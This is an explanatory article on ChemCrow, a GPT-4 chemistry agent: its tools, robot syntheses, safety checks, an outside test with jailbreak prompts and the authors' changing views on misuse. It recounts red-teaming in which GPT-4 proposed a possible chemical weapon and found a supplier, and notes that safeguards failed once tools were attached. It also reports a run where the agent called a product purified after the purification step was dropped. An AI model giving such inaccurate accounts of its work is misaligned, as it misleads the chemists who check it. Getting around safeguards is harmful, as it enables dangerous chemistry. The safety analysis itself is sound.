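# ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on GPT-4, and its safety checks

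## What ChemCrow is and how it carries out a chemistry task

ChemCrow is a chemistry agent, a program in which a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4) chooses and carries out steps, such as calling software, until it has finished a task. The software includes chemical databases, reaction predictors and a link to a robotic laboratory. A user types a request in English, such as one for a way to make a certain drug, and the program looks up information, runs predictions and writes an answer. In a few cases it also had a robot make the molecule.

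Andres M. Bran and Sam Cox led the work on ChemCrow, with Philippe Schwaller's group at EPFL (the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne), Andrew White's group at the University of Rochester, and IBM Research near Zurich. The team posted a first preprint in April 2023, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in May 2024. Schwaller explained in EPFL's *An AI leap into chemical synthesis* that ChemCrow is named after crows because they "are known to use tools well."

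In 2023, GPT-4 wrote fluently about chemistry but was often wrong. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* that it could not reliably multiply 12,345 by 98,765 or convert a molecule's systematic name into its structure. They attribute this to the design of such models, which predict the next piece of a text and do no exact calculation. Ordinary software does both tasks easily. But the programs for predicting reactions or planning syntheses sat in separate environments, took a long time to learn, and often required programming skills that laboratory chemists lack. ChemCrow puts the language model between the chemist and the programs. Bran, quoted in ETH Board's *An AI leap into chemical synthesis*, compared the result to a human expert with a calculator and databases.

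SMILES is a way of writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO, which represents two carbons and an oxygen, with the hydrogens implied. A CAS number is a registry number that identifies one chemical substance (64-17-5 for ethanol) but does not encode its structure. Databases differ in which of these they accept, so much of ChemCrow's work is converting between them. Synthesis planning means working out a sequence of reactions that produces a target molecule from purchasable chemicals.

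Bran and colleagues wanted ChemCrow to assist expert chemists and lower the entry barrier for non-experts. A lower barrier raises the problem of dual use, which is that the same knowledge or tool can be used for good or for harm. How much this matters in practice depends on uplift, which is what a person can do with an AI system beyond what they could do with other available means. Many of ChemCrow's own tools were already public, so they count among those other means.

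### The loop

GPT-4 only produces text, so the program has to turn that text into actions and the results back into text. It first gives the model a list of tools, which are pieces of software or databases that the agent can call by name, and describes what each is for and what input it expects. It also instructs the model to write where the task stands and what to do next under "Thought", the name of a tool under "Action", and the tool's input under "Action Input". Text generation then pauses while the program runs the tool and adds the result under "Observation". The model continues with another Thought, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

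This format comes from ReAct, a method Yao and colleagues published in 2022. The open-source framework LangChain connects the model to the tools. Bran and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness in its word choice, and told it to prefer the tools to its own knowledge.

The logs in ur-whitelab's *ChemCrow-runs*, a public collection from White's laboratory, make it possible to follow whole runs. One begins with the request "Plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent." It then goes as follows:

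1. **WebSearch.** The model needs a molecule to make, and searches for a common insect repellent. The Observation is a single word, DEET.
2. **Name2SMILES.** The name DEET goes in and its SMILES string comes out.
3. **ReactionPlanner.** The SMILES string goes to IBM's prediction service, which finds 16 routes. The tool selects one and returns it as a short written procedure with a single reaction step.
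4. **ExplosiveCheck.** The model asks about the product and the starting materials, and the tool reports no known explosive.
5. **ReactionExecute.** The SMILES string goes in again. The tool obtains a procedure, revises it until the robot's software accepts it, and asks a person for permission to start. The person types "yes", the robot works through the steps, and the Observation reports that the procedure is complete.
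6. **Final answer.** The model summarises what it did.

The user did not name the molecule or any of the tools, and the model chose the order of the calls. If the model breaks the format, the program returns "Invalid or incomplete response" as the Observation and the model tries again. This happened at the start of at least two other logged runs.

The insect-repellent log also contains two errors. The planner's text labels the product "DETA", an abbreviation for another compound, although the SMILES string next to it is correct. The final answer describes the product as purified, although ReactionExecute had deleted the purification step because the robot could not carry it out. The model had a hint of this, because the planner had written that no robot instruction existed for purifying. But the tool deleted the step internally and returned only a completion message to the model.

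A run can also go wrong when GPT-4 misreads a correct result. The supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes a small test of this, in which the team ran one task five times. The task was to predict what one starting material gives with each of two catalysts and to explain the difference. The prediction tool returned the correct products every time, but in two runs GPT-4 mistook one product's SMILES string for that of a different type of molecule and based a wrong explanation on it.

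### The tools

The paper gives the number of tools as 18, up from 13 in the first preprint, *ChemCrow* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023). But the paper's methods section describes 19, and one log shows 19 tools loaded, so the official number seems to leave one out.

| Kind | Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | WebSearch | a search query | extracts from the first page of Google results |
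| General | LitSearch | a question | an answer drawn from scientific papers, with references |
| General | Python REPL | program code | the result of running it |
| General | Human | a question to the user | the user's reply |
| Molecule | Name2SMILES | a name or CAS number | a SMILES string |
| Molecule | Name2CAS | a name or SMILES string | a CAS number |
| Molecule | SMILES2Price | a molecule | whether it is on sale, and the lowest price |
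| Molecule | SMILES2Weight | a SMILES string | the molecular weight |
| Molecule | Similarity | two molecules | their Tanimoto similarity |
| Molecule | ModifyMol | a SMILES string | one altered version of the molecule |
| Molecule | PatentCheck | a SMILES string | whether a patent exists for the molecule |
| Molecule | FuncGroups | a SMILES string | the functional groups (characteristic groups of atoms) in the molecule |
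| Safety | ControlledChemicalCheck | a CAS number or SMILES string | whether the molecule is a controlled chemical, meaning one on an official list of chemical weapons and their precursors |
| Safety | ExplosiveCheck | a name or CAS number | whether its hazard rating is "Explosive" |
| Safety | SafetySummary | a molecule | a summary of its hazards |
| Reaction | NameRXN | a reaction in SMILES | the reaction's name and class |
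| Reaction | ReactionPredict | starting materials | the predicted product |
| Reaction | ReactionPlanner | a target molecule | a route and a written procedure |
| Reaction | ReactionExecute | a target molecule | a run on the robot |

Most of the molecule tools are thin wrappers around existing databases. Name2SMILES, for instance, tries the supplier catalogue Chemspace, then the public database PubChem, and finally OPSIN, a program that works out the structure from the systematic name. These tools replace the step at which GPT-4 was most likely to invent something. They are also useful when GPT-4 chains them. In one logged task, the user wanted the boiling point of a reaction's product. ReactionPredict gave the product as SMILES, Name2CAS turned that into a CAS number, and a web search for the number found the boiling point.

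LitSearch converts the question and passages from papers into vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. It then selects the passages nearest to the question and summarises each one. A language model composes an answer from the summaries.

The Similarity tool compares two molecules by breaking each into small structural features, each roughly an atom and its immediate neighbours. If one molecule has *a* features, the other has *b*, and they share *c*, their Tanimoto similarity is *c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*), the shared features as a fraction of all the features in either. It runs from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical sets of features. ModifyMol turns a molecule into a similar one by applying a set of 50 well-tested reactions from medicinal chemistry.

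ChemCrow's reaction tools handle the hardest chemistry, and they rely mostly on models other than GPT-4. ReactionPredict and ReactionPlanner both use IBM's RXN service, in which a separate neural network translates the text of the starting materials into the text of the product. To plan a synthesis, the service runs this translation in reverse from the target and searches over several steps. According to the supplement, it would be unreasonable to expect ChemCrow to outperform the planning software it relies on.

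Several tools contain a language model. LitSearch and SafetySummary use one to summarise, and ReactionPlanner uses one to translate the machine-readable plan into English. That translation probably introduced the stray "DETA".

### From a predicted procedure to a robot

RoboRXN is IBM Research's cloud-connected robotic laboratory. IBM Research's *RoboRXN* compares the system to a model that can write a pizza recipe as well as look one up, and says the aim is to spare people the tedious work of programming commercial laboratory hardware. Chemistry World reported that users anywhere can submit a reaction for the robot to run and need little knowledge of robotics.

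A synthesis route gives the molecules at each stage, but the robot also needs instructions for handling them. Another IBM model therefore predicts a list of actions for each reaction, drawn from a small vocabulary (add, stir, concentrate, store and so on), together with the settings each action requires. ReactionExecute submits this list to RoboRXN, whose software checks it before the robot starts.

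The first version of the action list often fails the platform's check. Bran and colleagues give "not enough solvent" and "invalid purify action" as typical errors, which a person would normally have to correct by hand. ReactionExecute corrects them automatically. It fetches the action list with the platform's errors and warnings, a language model describes a correction in a sentence, and the tool changes the list and resubmits it, repeating these steps until no errors remain. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, the October 2023 preprint by Bran, Cox and colleagues, calls this function ActionCleaner.

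A person confirmed the launch in both of the logged robot runs, although according to the journal paper the loop removes the need for human intervention. In the run for one of the catalysts, the program also stopped for human help because RoboRXN did not recognise a starting material. A person typed a one-line rule for rewriting such entries. The model applied the rule, used it again on another ingredient without further help, and then dealt with an error about solvent volume by itself. The paper also acknowledges that automated chemistry platforms operate under "a heavy level of review and control by human operators".

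The errors in these examples all concern whether the robot can run the procedure, not whether the reaction will work or the product will be good. In the insect-repellent run, ChemCrow made the procedure valid by dropping the purification, which left the product less pure than planned.

### What the laboratory work produced

ChemCrow had the robot carry out four syntheses. One produced DEET, and the other three produced thiourea organocatalysts known as Schreiner's, Ricci's and Takemoto's catalysts. Organocatalysts are small organic molecules that speed up reactions without a metal. All four compounds were already in the literature, and each took a single reaction step. The model had more to work out for some requests than for others. One request asked it to find and make a thiourea catalyst for a well-known type of reaction, while the logged request for Takemoto's catalyst supplied the full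 chemical name.

The team confirmed the four products by mass spectrometry, which measures the mass of the molecules in a sample. Each measured value was within 0.2 units of the calculated one, which is good evidence that the intended compound was present. Mass alone cannot distinguish between molecules made of the same atoms in different arrangements, but the risk of a mix-up is small with such well-known reactions. The supplement gives no yield or purity for these products. Its written procedure for DEET also differs from the logged run in its steps and timing, so the sample the team analysed may have come from another run.

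Bran and colleagues write that someone with access to ChemCrow's tools could have used them individually "with likely the same result". By their account, the four syntheses show that a language model can operate the planning software and the robot in sequence, but not that it can do chemistry that was out of reach before.

The remaining result is a new chromophore, a compound that absorbs light at particular wavelengths. The user gave ChemCrow a published dataset of measured properties for 20,247 combinations of chromophore and solvent. The user told it to clean the data, keep only the measurements in one solvent, and train a random forest (a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees) to predict the wavelength of strongest absorption. ChemCrow was then to apply the model to a pool of candidates and propose a synthesis for the one whose predicted wavelength was closest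 to 369 nanometres. ChemCrow wrote and ran the code, and its model had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 37 nanometres.

The pool held 35 candidates. According to the supplement, they came from applying the same 50 medicinal-chemistry reactions to materials in stock at the robotic facility, then discarding any molecule that appeared in patents or PubChem or had no predicted route from the stock. The request starts from this pool, so much of the narrowing had happened before ChemCrow picked a molecule and predicted a two-step synthesis for it.

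People synthesized the chromophore. A figure in the October 2023 preprint by Bran and colleagues lists "Synthesize proposed molecule" under human actions, along with confirming the product and measuring its absorption. The procedure in the supplement fits this, since it uses ordinary round-bottom flasks, whereas the four robot syntheses used steel reactors. The abstract's statement that ChemCrow "guided the discovery" is accurate, but someone reading quickly could easily mistake the chromophore for a fifth robot synthesis.

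The new compound absorbed most strongly at 336 nm, 33 nm short of the 369 nm target. That is about the miss to expect from a model with a 37 nm error, but it is still not very accurate. The most similar molecule in the training data, with a Tanimoto similarity of only 0.385, absorbs at 347 nm, so using its value as the prediction would have been off by only 11 nm. With one molecule made and measured, it is hard to say how much the screening helped.

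## The safety checks built into ChemCrow

Three of ChemCrow's tools deal with safety, and each looks up a molecule in public lists or databases. ControlledChemicalCheck checks whether it is a chemical weapon or a precursor to one, ExplosiveCheck checks whether it is an explosive, and SafetySummary describes its hazards and how to handle it.

### The control lists and the similarity warning

ControlledChemicalCheck uses two official lists. The first is the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons. According to *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare* (2021), 193 states had joined the treaty by then. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some small-scale civilian uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in large quantities. Each schedule has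 a part A for the weapons agents and a part B for their precursors. The second list comes from the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls, and contains only precursors.

Costanzi (2023) points out that the Australia Group names every chemical individually, while some entries in the schedules describe whole families, including members nobody has made yet. Matching a substance to such lists is hard, so the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* proposes software to do it for customs officers, many of whom lack extensive training in chemistry.

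ChemCrow's tool accepts a CAS number or a SMILES string. If the molecule is on either list, the agent stops immediately. If it isn't, the tool computes the molecule's Tanimoto similarity to the molecules in its database and gives a warning if the highest score is above 0.35.

Suppose an unlisted molecule has 20 structural features, a listed one has 25, and they share 12. The similarity is 12 / (20 + 25 − 12) = 12/33, or about 0.36, which triggers a warning. If they shared 11 features, the similarity would be 11/34, or about 0.32, with no warning.

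A score of 0.35 indicates a fairly loose resemblance. In the supplement by Bran and colleagues, the three molecules in the training data most similar to ChemCrow's new chromophore score 0.373, 0.380 and 0.385. If the chromophore were on a control list, all three would be close enough to trigger a warning, assuming the scores are based on the same kind of structural features. Yet the molecule scoring 0.373 absorbs light at 415 nm and the chromophore at 336 nm, so molecules this similar can still differ a lot in the property of interest.

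Taking the highest score also makes false alarms more likely as the list grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmless molecule has a 1% chance of scoring above 0.35 against any one entry. If the entries were independent, its chance of triggering a warning against a list of 100 would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real entries resemble one another, which would lower the figure, but the threshold still has to be chosen for a particular list.

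In their October 2023 preprint, Bran and colleagues describe the safety check only as a lookup by CAS number. The journal version adds SMILES as an input and a similarity comparison with listed molecules.

### Hazard labels and safety summaries

ExplosiveCheck takes a common name, a systematic name or a CAS number and looks up the substance in PubChem. It reads the hazard classification under the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a United Nations scheme that gives chemicals standard hazard classes, warning symbols and signal words. It checks only for the rating "Explosive" and returns a warning or an error if it finds it. Ethanol, for example, passes even though it carries the signal word "Danger" and is classified as a flammable liquid and an eye irritant.

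SafetySummary has a language model summarize PubChem's data on a molecule under four headings: risks to the person handling it, GHS information, environmental risks, and societal impact, which here means whether the substance is a known controlled chemical. Where PubChem has no information, GPT-4 may fill the gap from its own knowledge, but it is instructed to mark clearly where it does so. A chemist can then check those parts elsewhere, but Bran and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4 followed the instruction.

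### When the checks run

An agent's developers can enforce a safety rule in code, which runs regardless of what the model writes, or put the rule in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. Bran and colleagues describe ChemCrow's guidelines as a combination of hard-coded and prompted ones, but don't say which are which. Their tool descriptions suggest that the program automatically calls ControlledChemicalCheck when a user asks for a synthesis method or asks for a synthesis to be run, and ExplosiveCheck when a user asks for a method. The broader instruction to look up safety information before going further seems to depend on the prompt, as does the use of SafetySummary.

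In the log of the insect-repellent run, the model itself called ExplosiveCheck after the planner had returned a route. ControlledChemicalCheck does not appear as a separate step. It may have run inside another tool, in which case the log would not list it separately.

The difference matters because, with a prompted check, GPT-4 may not call the tool or may misread its result. It misread correct tool results in two of the five repeated runs on the catalyst question. A hard-coded stop avoids both problems if the program has identified the molecule correctly.

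The journal paper gives one example of a request that the agent completes and one that it stops. In the first, the user asks for a synthesis of the painkiller paracetamol and for safety information. The molecule isn't a controlled chemical, so the run continues and the answer includes general laboratory precautions. In the second, the molecule is a controlled chemical, so the agent stops and warns that proposing compounds with similar properties is illegal and unethical. The paper has no example of the similarity warning, so it is unclear what GPT-4 usually does after receiving one.

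### Permission and access

ReactionExecute requires the user's permission before RoboRXN starts a synthesis. Users can also tell the agent to wait for permission before other steps, such as continuing a data analysis. These pauses give a chemist a chance to catch the agent's mistakes. They do little to stop a user with bad intentions, because the person who approves the synthesis is normally the person who requested it.

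The people who run the laboratory are a more independent control. Bran and colleagues mention heavy human review on automated chemistry platforms, but they do not describe what anyone at IBM reviewed before ChemCrow's syntheses. In their October 2023 preprint, they thank IBM's team for limited access "for the sole scope of executing the reported syntheses". This limit is probably the strongest restriction on ChemCrow's laboratory work, because it does not depend on software recognising a dangerous molecule.

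The public code contains 12 of the 18 tools in the paper. An earlier version of ChemCrow's page on the Python Package Index, a site from which people install software, gave "API usage restrictions and dual-use concern" as the reasons for the omissions. The API restrictions are limits on using the outside services that the tools call. A later version of the page mentions only these restrictions. People who download the package also don't get the team's access to the robot.

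### What the checks can and cannot detect

ChemCrow's safety checks use control lists, similarity scores and hazard labels, which describe a molecule but not what the user wants it for. Many precursors on the control lists have ordinary industrial uses, so the checks stop a chemist with a legitimate reason to make one just as they stop anyone else. A user could also cause harm with a chemical that isn't on the lists.

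Structure is also an imperfect guide to hazard. Methanol and ethanol differ by only one carbon and two hydrogens, but methanol is far more poisonous. Ethylene glycol, a toxic antifreeze, differs just as little from propylene glycol, which manufacturers use in food and medicines. A similarity score is a reasonable way to decide which molecules to examine more closely, and a warning suits that purpose better than an automatic stop.

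Bran and colleagues introduce the safety tools as a way to assess "any proposed molecule, reaction or procedure", but none of the three takes a reaction or procedure as input. Two substances that are stable on their own can react violently together, and the danger also depends on temperature and scale. New molecules may also lack hazard labels. ChemCrow picked its chromophore from a pool that excluded everything in PubChem, so ExplosiveCheck had no PubChem label to read.

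Neither the journal paper nor its supplement gives miss or false-alarm rates for any of the tools, or explains why the threshold is set at 0.35. A first step toward measuring these rates would be to run the similarity check on a few thousand ordinary commercial compounds and count the warnings.

### SciGuard's test of ChemCrow

The closest thing to an outside test of ChemCrow is *Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduces SciGuard, an agent that controls what passes between a user and a set of chemistry models, and compares it with ChemCrow and several language models.

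Like ChemCrow, SciGuard uses a language model that calls tools, but its main job is managing risk. Its prompt contains safety principles, guidelines and worked examples. For each request, it can retrieve relevant laws and hazard data, run models that predict properties such as toxicity, and then answer, ask for confirmation or refuse. It also keeps a history of interactions, so it can consider a request alongside earlier ones. It tries to judge what the user intends, which a check against a list doesn't do.

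He and colleagues scored answers for harmlessness from 1 to 5, where 5 means completely harmless, and for helpfulness on a similar scale. Their test included jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

| Test | GPT-4 | ChemCrow | SciGuard with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness on 432 malicious requests | 4.89 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Harmlessness on 60 jailbreak prompts | 4.33 | 4.88 | 5.00 |
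| Correct answers to 70 questions on law | 68.6% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| Correct answers on chemical hazards | 87.5% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness on 115 harmless requests | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

On the malicious requests, ChemCrow scored only 0.03 above plain GPT-4, which already refused or gave harmless answers to most of them. The gap was larger on the jailbreak prompts. But the scores are for complete answers, so they don't separate the effect of ChemCrow's safety tools from that of its prompt or of GPT-4's own training. He et al. also used the public code, which lacks some of the tools described in the ChemCrow paper. They include one example of a risky request that ChemCrow answered despite its safety mechanisms.

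ChemCrow got the lowest helpfulness score on 6 of 115 harmless requests (5.2%), compared with 3 for GPT-4 and none for SciGuard. That share is a rough upper limit on ChemCrow's mistaken refusals, because the lowest score covers both refusals and any other failure to resolve the question. It doesn't measure the effect of the 0.35 threshold in particular.

ChemCrow did worse than GPT-4 on the hazard questions, even though it could look hazards up. It also did worse on the law questions about chemical weapons, answering 4 of 9 correctly (44%) against GPT-4's 7 of 9 (78%). Nine questions are too few to conclude much, but the scores illustrate that being able to check a list does not give the agent knowledge of the law.

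SciGuard's perfect scores also need some caution, because a top score on this test is too easy to get to show how much SciGuard's elaborate design adds. Llama-2-7B, a small model that answered only 39% of the hazard questions correctly, scored 4.95 on the malicious requests, higher than ChemCrow. A program that refused everything would get 5 for harmlessness, and He and colleagues included one in the test on harmless requests to show that it would get 1 for helpfulness. On the jailbreak prompts, GPT-4 also reached 5.00 when a reminder to behave responsibly was added before and after each request.

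GPT-4 also scored the answers, using background information that He and colleagues supplied on each substance. They compared its scores with those of three people on 60 answers and found fairly strong agreement. These steps are better than relying on the model alone, because Bran and colleagues had found that GPT-4 could prefer fluent but incorrect chemistry when it lacked the knowledge to judge an answer.

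Removing the principles and guidelines from SciGuard's prompt noticeably lowered its harmlessness scores. When it could not retrieve legal texts, its score on the law questions fell from 84.3% to 64.3%, below that of plain GPT-4. Much of its performance therefore comes from the written rules and legal texts. Its judgement of intent depends on what users write about themselves and their work, which may be incomplete or false, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

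### Later safeguards

ChemMCP is a collection of chemistry tools that other language-model programs can call. Its safety tool, described in OSU NLP Group's *SafetyCheck* (2025), comes close to combining SafetySummary and ControlledChemicalCheck. It uses PubChem's data, checks whether a molecule is a controlled chemical or similar to one, and writes a summary under the same four headings. For ethanol, the summary mentions flammability, harm to aquatic life and the regulation of alcoholic drinks, but does not mark which statements came from PubChem and which from the language model. The tool only outputs text, so whether a worrying summary stops anything depends on the program that receives it, whereas ChemCrow's list check stops the agent directly.

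Other proposals put more of the control outside the model. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* that ChemCrow and SciGuard address specific risks but lack a systematic approach to the rest. They want users of science agents to train for a licence, with every session logged under that licence, and want experts to approve the use of critical tools. Licensing would take account of who the user is, which ChemCrow's checks do not. It would also burden ordinary chemists and be hard to enforce for software that anyone can download.

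A laboratory can enforce limits more easily. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) recommends separating what a model can propose from what it is allowed to do. The suggested controls include identity checks, a restricted chemical inventory, lists of permitted actions, approval in stages and an independent emergency stop. The reasoning is that safety "cannot depend solely on one generative model approving another". This is also a fair objection to relying on SciGuard alone. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests matching the controls to the tool, so looking up a molecule would need less oversight than buying chemicals or operating an instrument. ChemCrow already does this in a basic way by asking permission before it starts the robot.

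*Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper about accidents in automated laboratories, starts from the problem that a command can be a valid instruction and still be physically unsafe. ChemCrow's repair loop, for instance, only makes a procedure valid for RoboRXN's software.

The proposed remedy is a controller that limits the agent's commands as the experiment runs. If a reactor must stay below 80°C, the safety margin is 80°C minus the current temperature, and the controller lets that margin shrink by no more than a fixed fraction of itself per minute. With a fraction of 0.1, the reactor may warm by at most 2°C per minute at 60°C, but only 0.5°C per minute at 75°C. When the agent asks for faster heating, the controller substitutes the closest command that respects the limit. Before the experiment starts, the system also simulates the planned operation, tests it against the laboratory's rules, and aborts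 if a test fails. The safety guarantee holds only if the sensors and the model of the equipment are accurate enough. It covers accidents but not misuse, because a temperature limit doesn't restrict what the product is used for.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) builds on Safe-SDL and adds a check that ChemCrow's three tools lack, using a simulation to reject combinations of chemicals that could react dangerously. Scientists can also review a reconstruction of each run alongside video of the robot. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), the agent chooses and interprets measurements within limits that people have approved, while separate laboratory software keeps control of the instruments and experimental records. That paper also notes that it is still unclear how safeguards such as human oversight, automatic cut-offs and action logs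 should work together in a single laboratory.

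## What the authors said about misuse, from first preprint to journal

Before ChemCrow existed, Andrew White was one of about 50 outside experts OpenAI hired in 2022 to look for harmful uses of GPT-4 before its release, a practice known as red teaming. In the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) reported that White had got GPT-4 to propose a possible chemical weapon. He had also connected the model to outside sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to have the compound made. White told the newspaper that GPT-4 would help everyone do chemistry faster and more accurately, but that there was "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry". The article appeared on 14 April 2023, three days after the first ChemCrow preprint. According to Murgia, OpenAI used the testers' findings to keep such answers out of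 the released model.

White gave a fuller account in late 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*. GPT-4's first answers about chemical weapons alarmed him because they looked convincing. When he drew the structures and traced the atoms from step to step, he found that the model had made the chemistry up. For about two months he thought there was nothing to worry about. He changed his mind around the end of November 2022, when he connected the model to tools and it began to make real progress. He also found the safeguards OpenAI was building "had no influence whatsoever" once the model was calling tools. This work eventually led to ChemCrow. White was describing an unfinished model from memory, and OpenAI had several more months to work on the safeguards before the release in March 2023.

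Another tester, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, was less worried. She spent about ten hours on military and security questions, mostly with a version of GPT-4 that lacked the safety training. "I didn't think it was that scary," she told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*. But she was judging GPT-4 by itself, and she said the question would need more thought if someone connected it to other systems. White had not been very worried about GPT-4 by itself either, after checking its chemistry.

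Researchers had already shown in March 2022 that MegaSyn, a drug-discovery company's molecule generator, could design thousands of new toxic molecules within hours, as Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) recount in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*.

### The warnings of April and June 2023

In the abstract of the first preprint, dated 11 April 2023, Bran and colleagues warned of "a significant risk of misuse". In the text, they called language models' safeguards "fragile" once a developer supplies tools, which matches what White says he saw the previous winter. They also included an example of misuse.

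The hosts of Latent Space's *Automating Science*, who interviewed White in January 2026, write that the preprint caused intense anxiety about chemical and biological weapons. By their account, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, presented the paper to the president in a 30-minute slot. Security agencies also met with White's side and asked how such an agent would change the time a country needs to develop nuclear weapons. This attention shows that officials took the paper seriously, but it is weak evidence of what ChemCrow could do. Its tools plan reactions between organic molecules and have no obvious use in nuclear weapons research.

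In the June 2023 version, the team kept the warning and added that the new safety measures were designed to be hard to bypass. Neither the October preprint nor the journal article repeats that claim.

### The October preprint and the journal article

The October 2023 version no longer discusses dual use, and its abstract no longer mentions risk. It discusses only "unintended risks", meaning accidents and mistakes. Bran and colleagues describe ControlledChemicalCheck, which looks for chemical weapons and their precursors, as a tool "created to reduce unintended risks", although it is a check against deliberate misuse.

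The journal article of May 2024 follows the October text closely, with a few changes that bear on safety.

| Subject | October 2023 preprint | Journal article, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Further safeguards | Suggests more safety checks and expert review | Extensive mitigation "not currently essential" |
| ChemCrow's safety guidelines | Hard-coded | Partly hard-coded, partly in the prompt |
| What stops a run | A controlled chemical | A reaction "deemed dangerous" |
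| Using the tools without ChemCrow | Not discussed | "Likely the same result", given access |
| Closing advice | Access controls, safety guidelines and ethical policies | The same |

The first row shows the largest change. In the October version, the paragraph on accidents ended by suggesting expert review as a more general safeguard. In the journal article, Bran and colleagues instead say that extensive mitigation is not currently essential, because ChemCrow "presents risks similar to that of using the individual open-source tools". They add that developers should consider such measures if new tools bring notable new risks.

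This seems inconsistent with the closing advice, which still recommends access controls. The two are compatible if access controls don't count as "extensive", but the article does not define the word. It also doesn't explain why the dual-use discussion was removed. Bran and colleagues cite the similarity to existing tools only as a reason for needing few safeguards.

The developers made a similar change to the public software's notes, dropping dual-use concern as a reason for leaving out tools. The sample code on the early ChemCrow page loads a version of GPT-4 dated 13 June 2023, so they were still citing dual use in mid-June 2023 or later. On the page for version 0.3.24, they added links to an online demo and the experiment logs, but they didn't explain the new wording there either.

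### Accidents, faulty reasoning and intellectual property

Both the first preprint and the journal article also cover three risks that don't depend on bad intentions.

Laboratories normally admit only people with proper training, but someone without it could follow ChemCrow's recommendations elsewhere and get hurt. Bran and colleagues address this risk mainly with ChemCrow's safety lookups. They also credit the automatic repair of robot procedures with "alleviating lab safety concerns". That seems too generous, because the repairs only make a procedure acceptable to the robot's software.

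ChemCrow's reasoning can go wrong when GPT-4 chooses the wrong tool, gives a tool bad input, or misinterprets a correct result, or when a tool returns a wrong result that GPT-4 then builds on. Bran and colleagues expect expert-designed tools to reduce the errors that come from GPT-4 inventing chemistry. For other errors, they suggest better training data, a built-in validation or peer-review step, and encouraging users to check answers against the literature and expert opinion.

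The team has little control over the training data, because OpenAI trains GPT-4. Users' checks work best when the users are experts, who can often tell when a proposed reaction looks odd. A non-expert would have to find an expert or learn enough chemistry to read the literature, which is much of the work that ChemCrow is supposed to save. A validation step would help both groups, but the validator would need to be better at chemistry than GPT-4 was when the team used it to grade answers.

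Bran and colleagues ask for clearer intellectual property rules on who owns the syntheses an agent generates and what happens if its output infringes someone's rights. They recommend working out the rules with lawyers and industry. ChemCrow's PatentCheck tool addresses only a small part of these questions. It looks molecules up in a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a large set that can produce false matches. The tool may therefore report a patent on a molecule that has none, but it should not miss a molecule on its list if the SMILES string is written in the same form. It doesn't check for patents on methods of making a molecule or on uses for it.

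### Does ChemCrow add risk beyond its tools?

The journal article's case for light safeguards depends on the claim that ChemCrow is about as risky as its tools are separately. The claim has considerable merit, since IBM's planner was predicting routes before ChemCrow called it, and PubChem is open to everyone. ChemCrow does not improve the predictions it gets from these services. A chemist who already knows the software could copy a molecule from one program to the next and get much the same answer.

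White started with GPT-4 and found that adding tools made it far more capable. Bran and colleagues start with the tools and say that adding GPT-4 changes the result very little. These findings can both be true because they come from different comparisons. White's is the relevant one for judging how safe a language model is, and it supports the April warning about fragile safeguards. Judging uplift requires starting from what a person could do anyway, which is closer to the comparison in the journal article.

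That comparison still depends on who the person is. Bran and colleagues justify building ChemCrow by saying that existing tools are hard to learn and connect, and they say in the same article that it lowers barriers for non-experts. Suppose a task takes five independent tool calls in a row, and an experienced user and the agent each get every call right 95% of the time. Either would complete the task about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A newcomer who gets each call right 70% of the time would succeed about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). In this example, ChemCrow doesn't improve the experienced user's chance of success, but it more than quadruples the newcomer's. If ChemCrow helps newcomers with ordinary chemistry, it could presumably help some of them with harmful chemistry too, except where a safeguard stops them.

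The experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI raised a similar concern. Gaulkin quotes their conclusion that a key risk was the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" in a form that a non-expert could understand. They were concerned that the model would reduce the time and skill needed to find and understand this information.

How much this matters for weapons depends on the other obstacles to making them. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 notes that information is only one of the things someone would need. John Burden, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Gaulkin that he wasn't sure research was the biggest obstacle, although he worried about the time such an agent could save. If the main obstacles are materials, equipment and practical skill, an agent that only gives advice may add little risk even when it makes planning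 much easier. This argument supports the journal article's conclusion better than the one about individual tools, because it takes into account that ChemCrow makes the tools easier to use.

The argument applies less well to an agent with a robot, since a robot can replace some of the practical skill. The phrase "individual open-source tools" is also inaccurate for this version. Bran and colleagues describe RoboRXN and the software behind NameRXN as proprietary, and say that their claim about getting the same result holds only for people who have access to the tools. Most people don't have access to IBM's robot, so much of the reassurance about the full system comes from IBM's control over who can use the laboratory. The argument from existing tools fits the public package better, because that package has fewer tools and no access to the robot.

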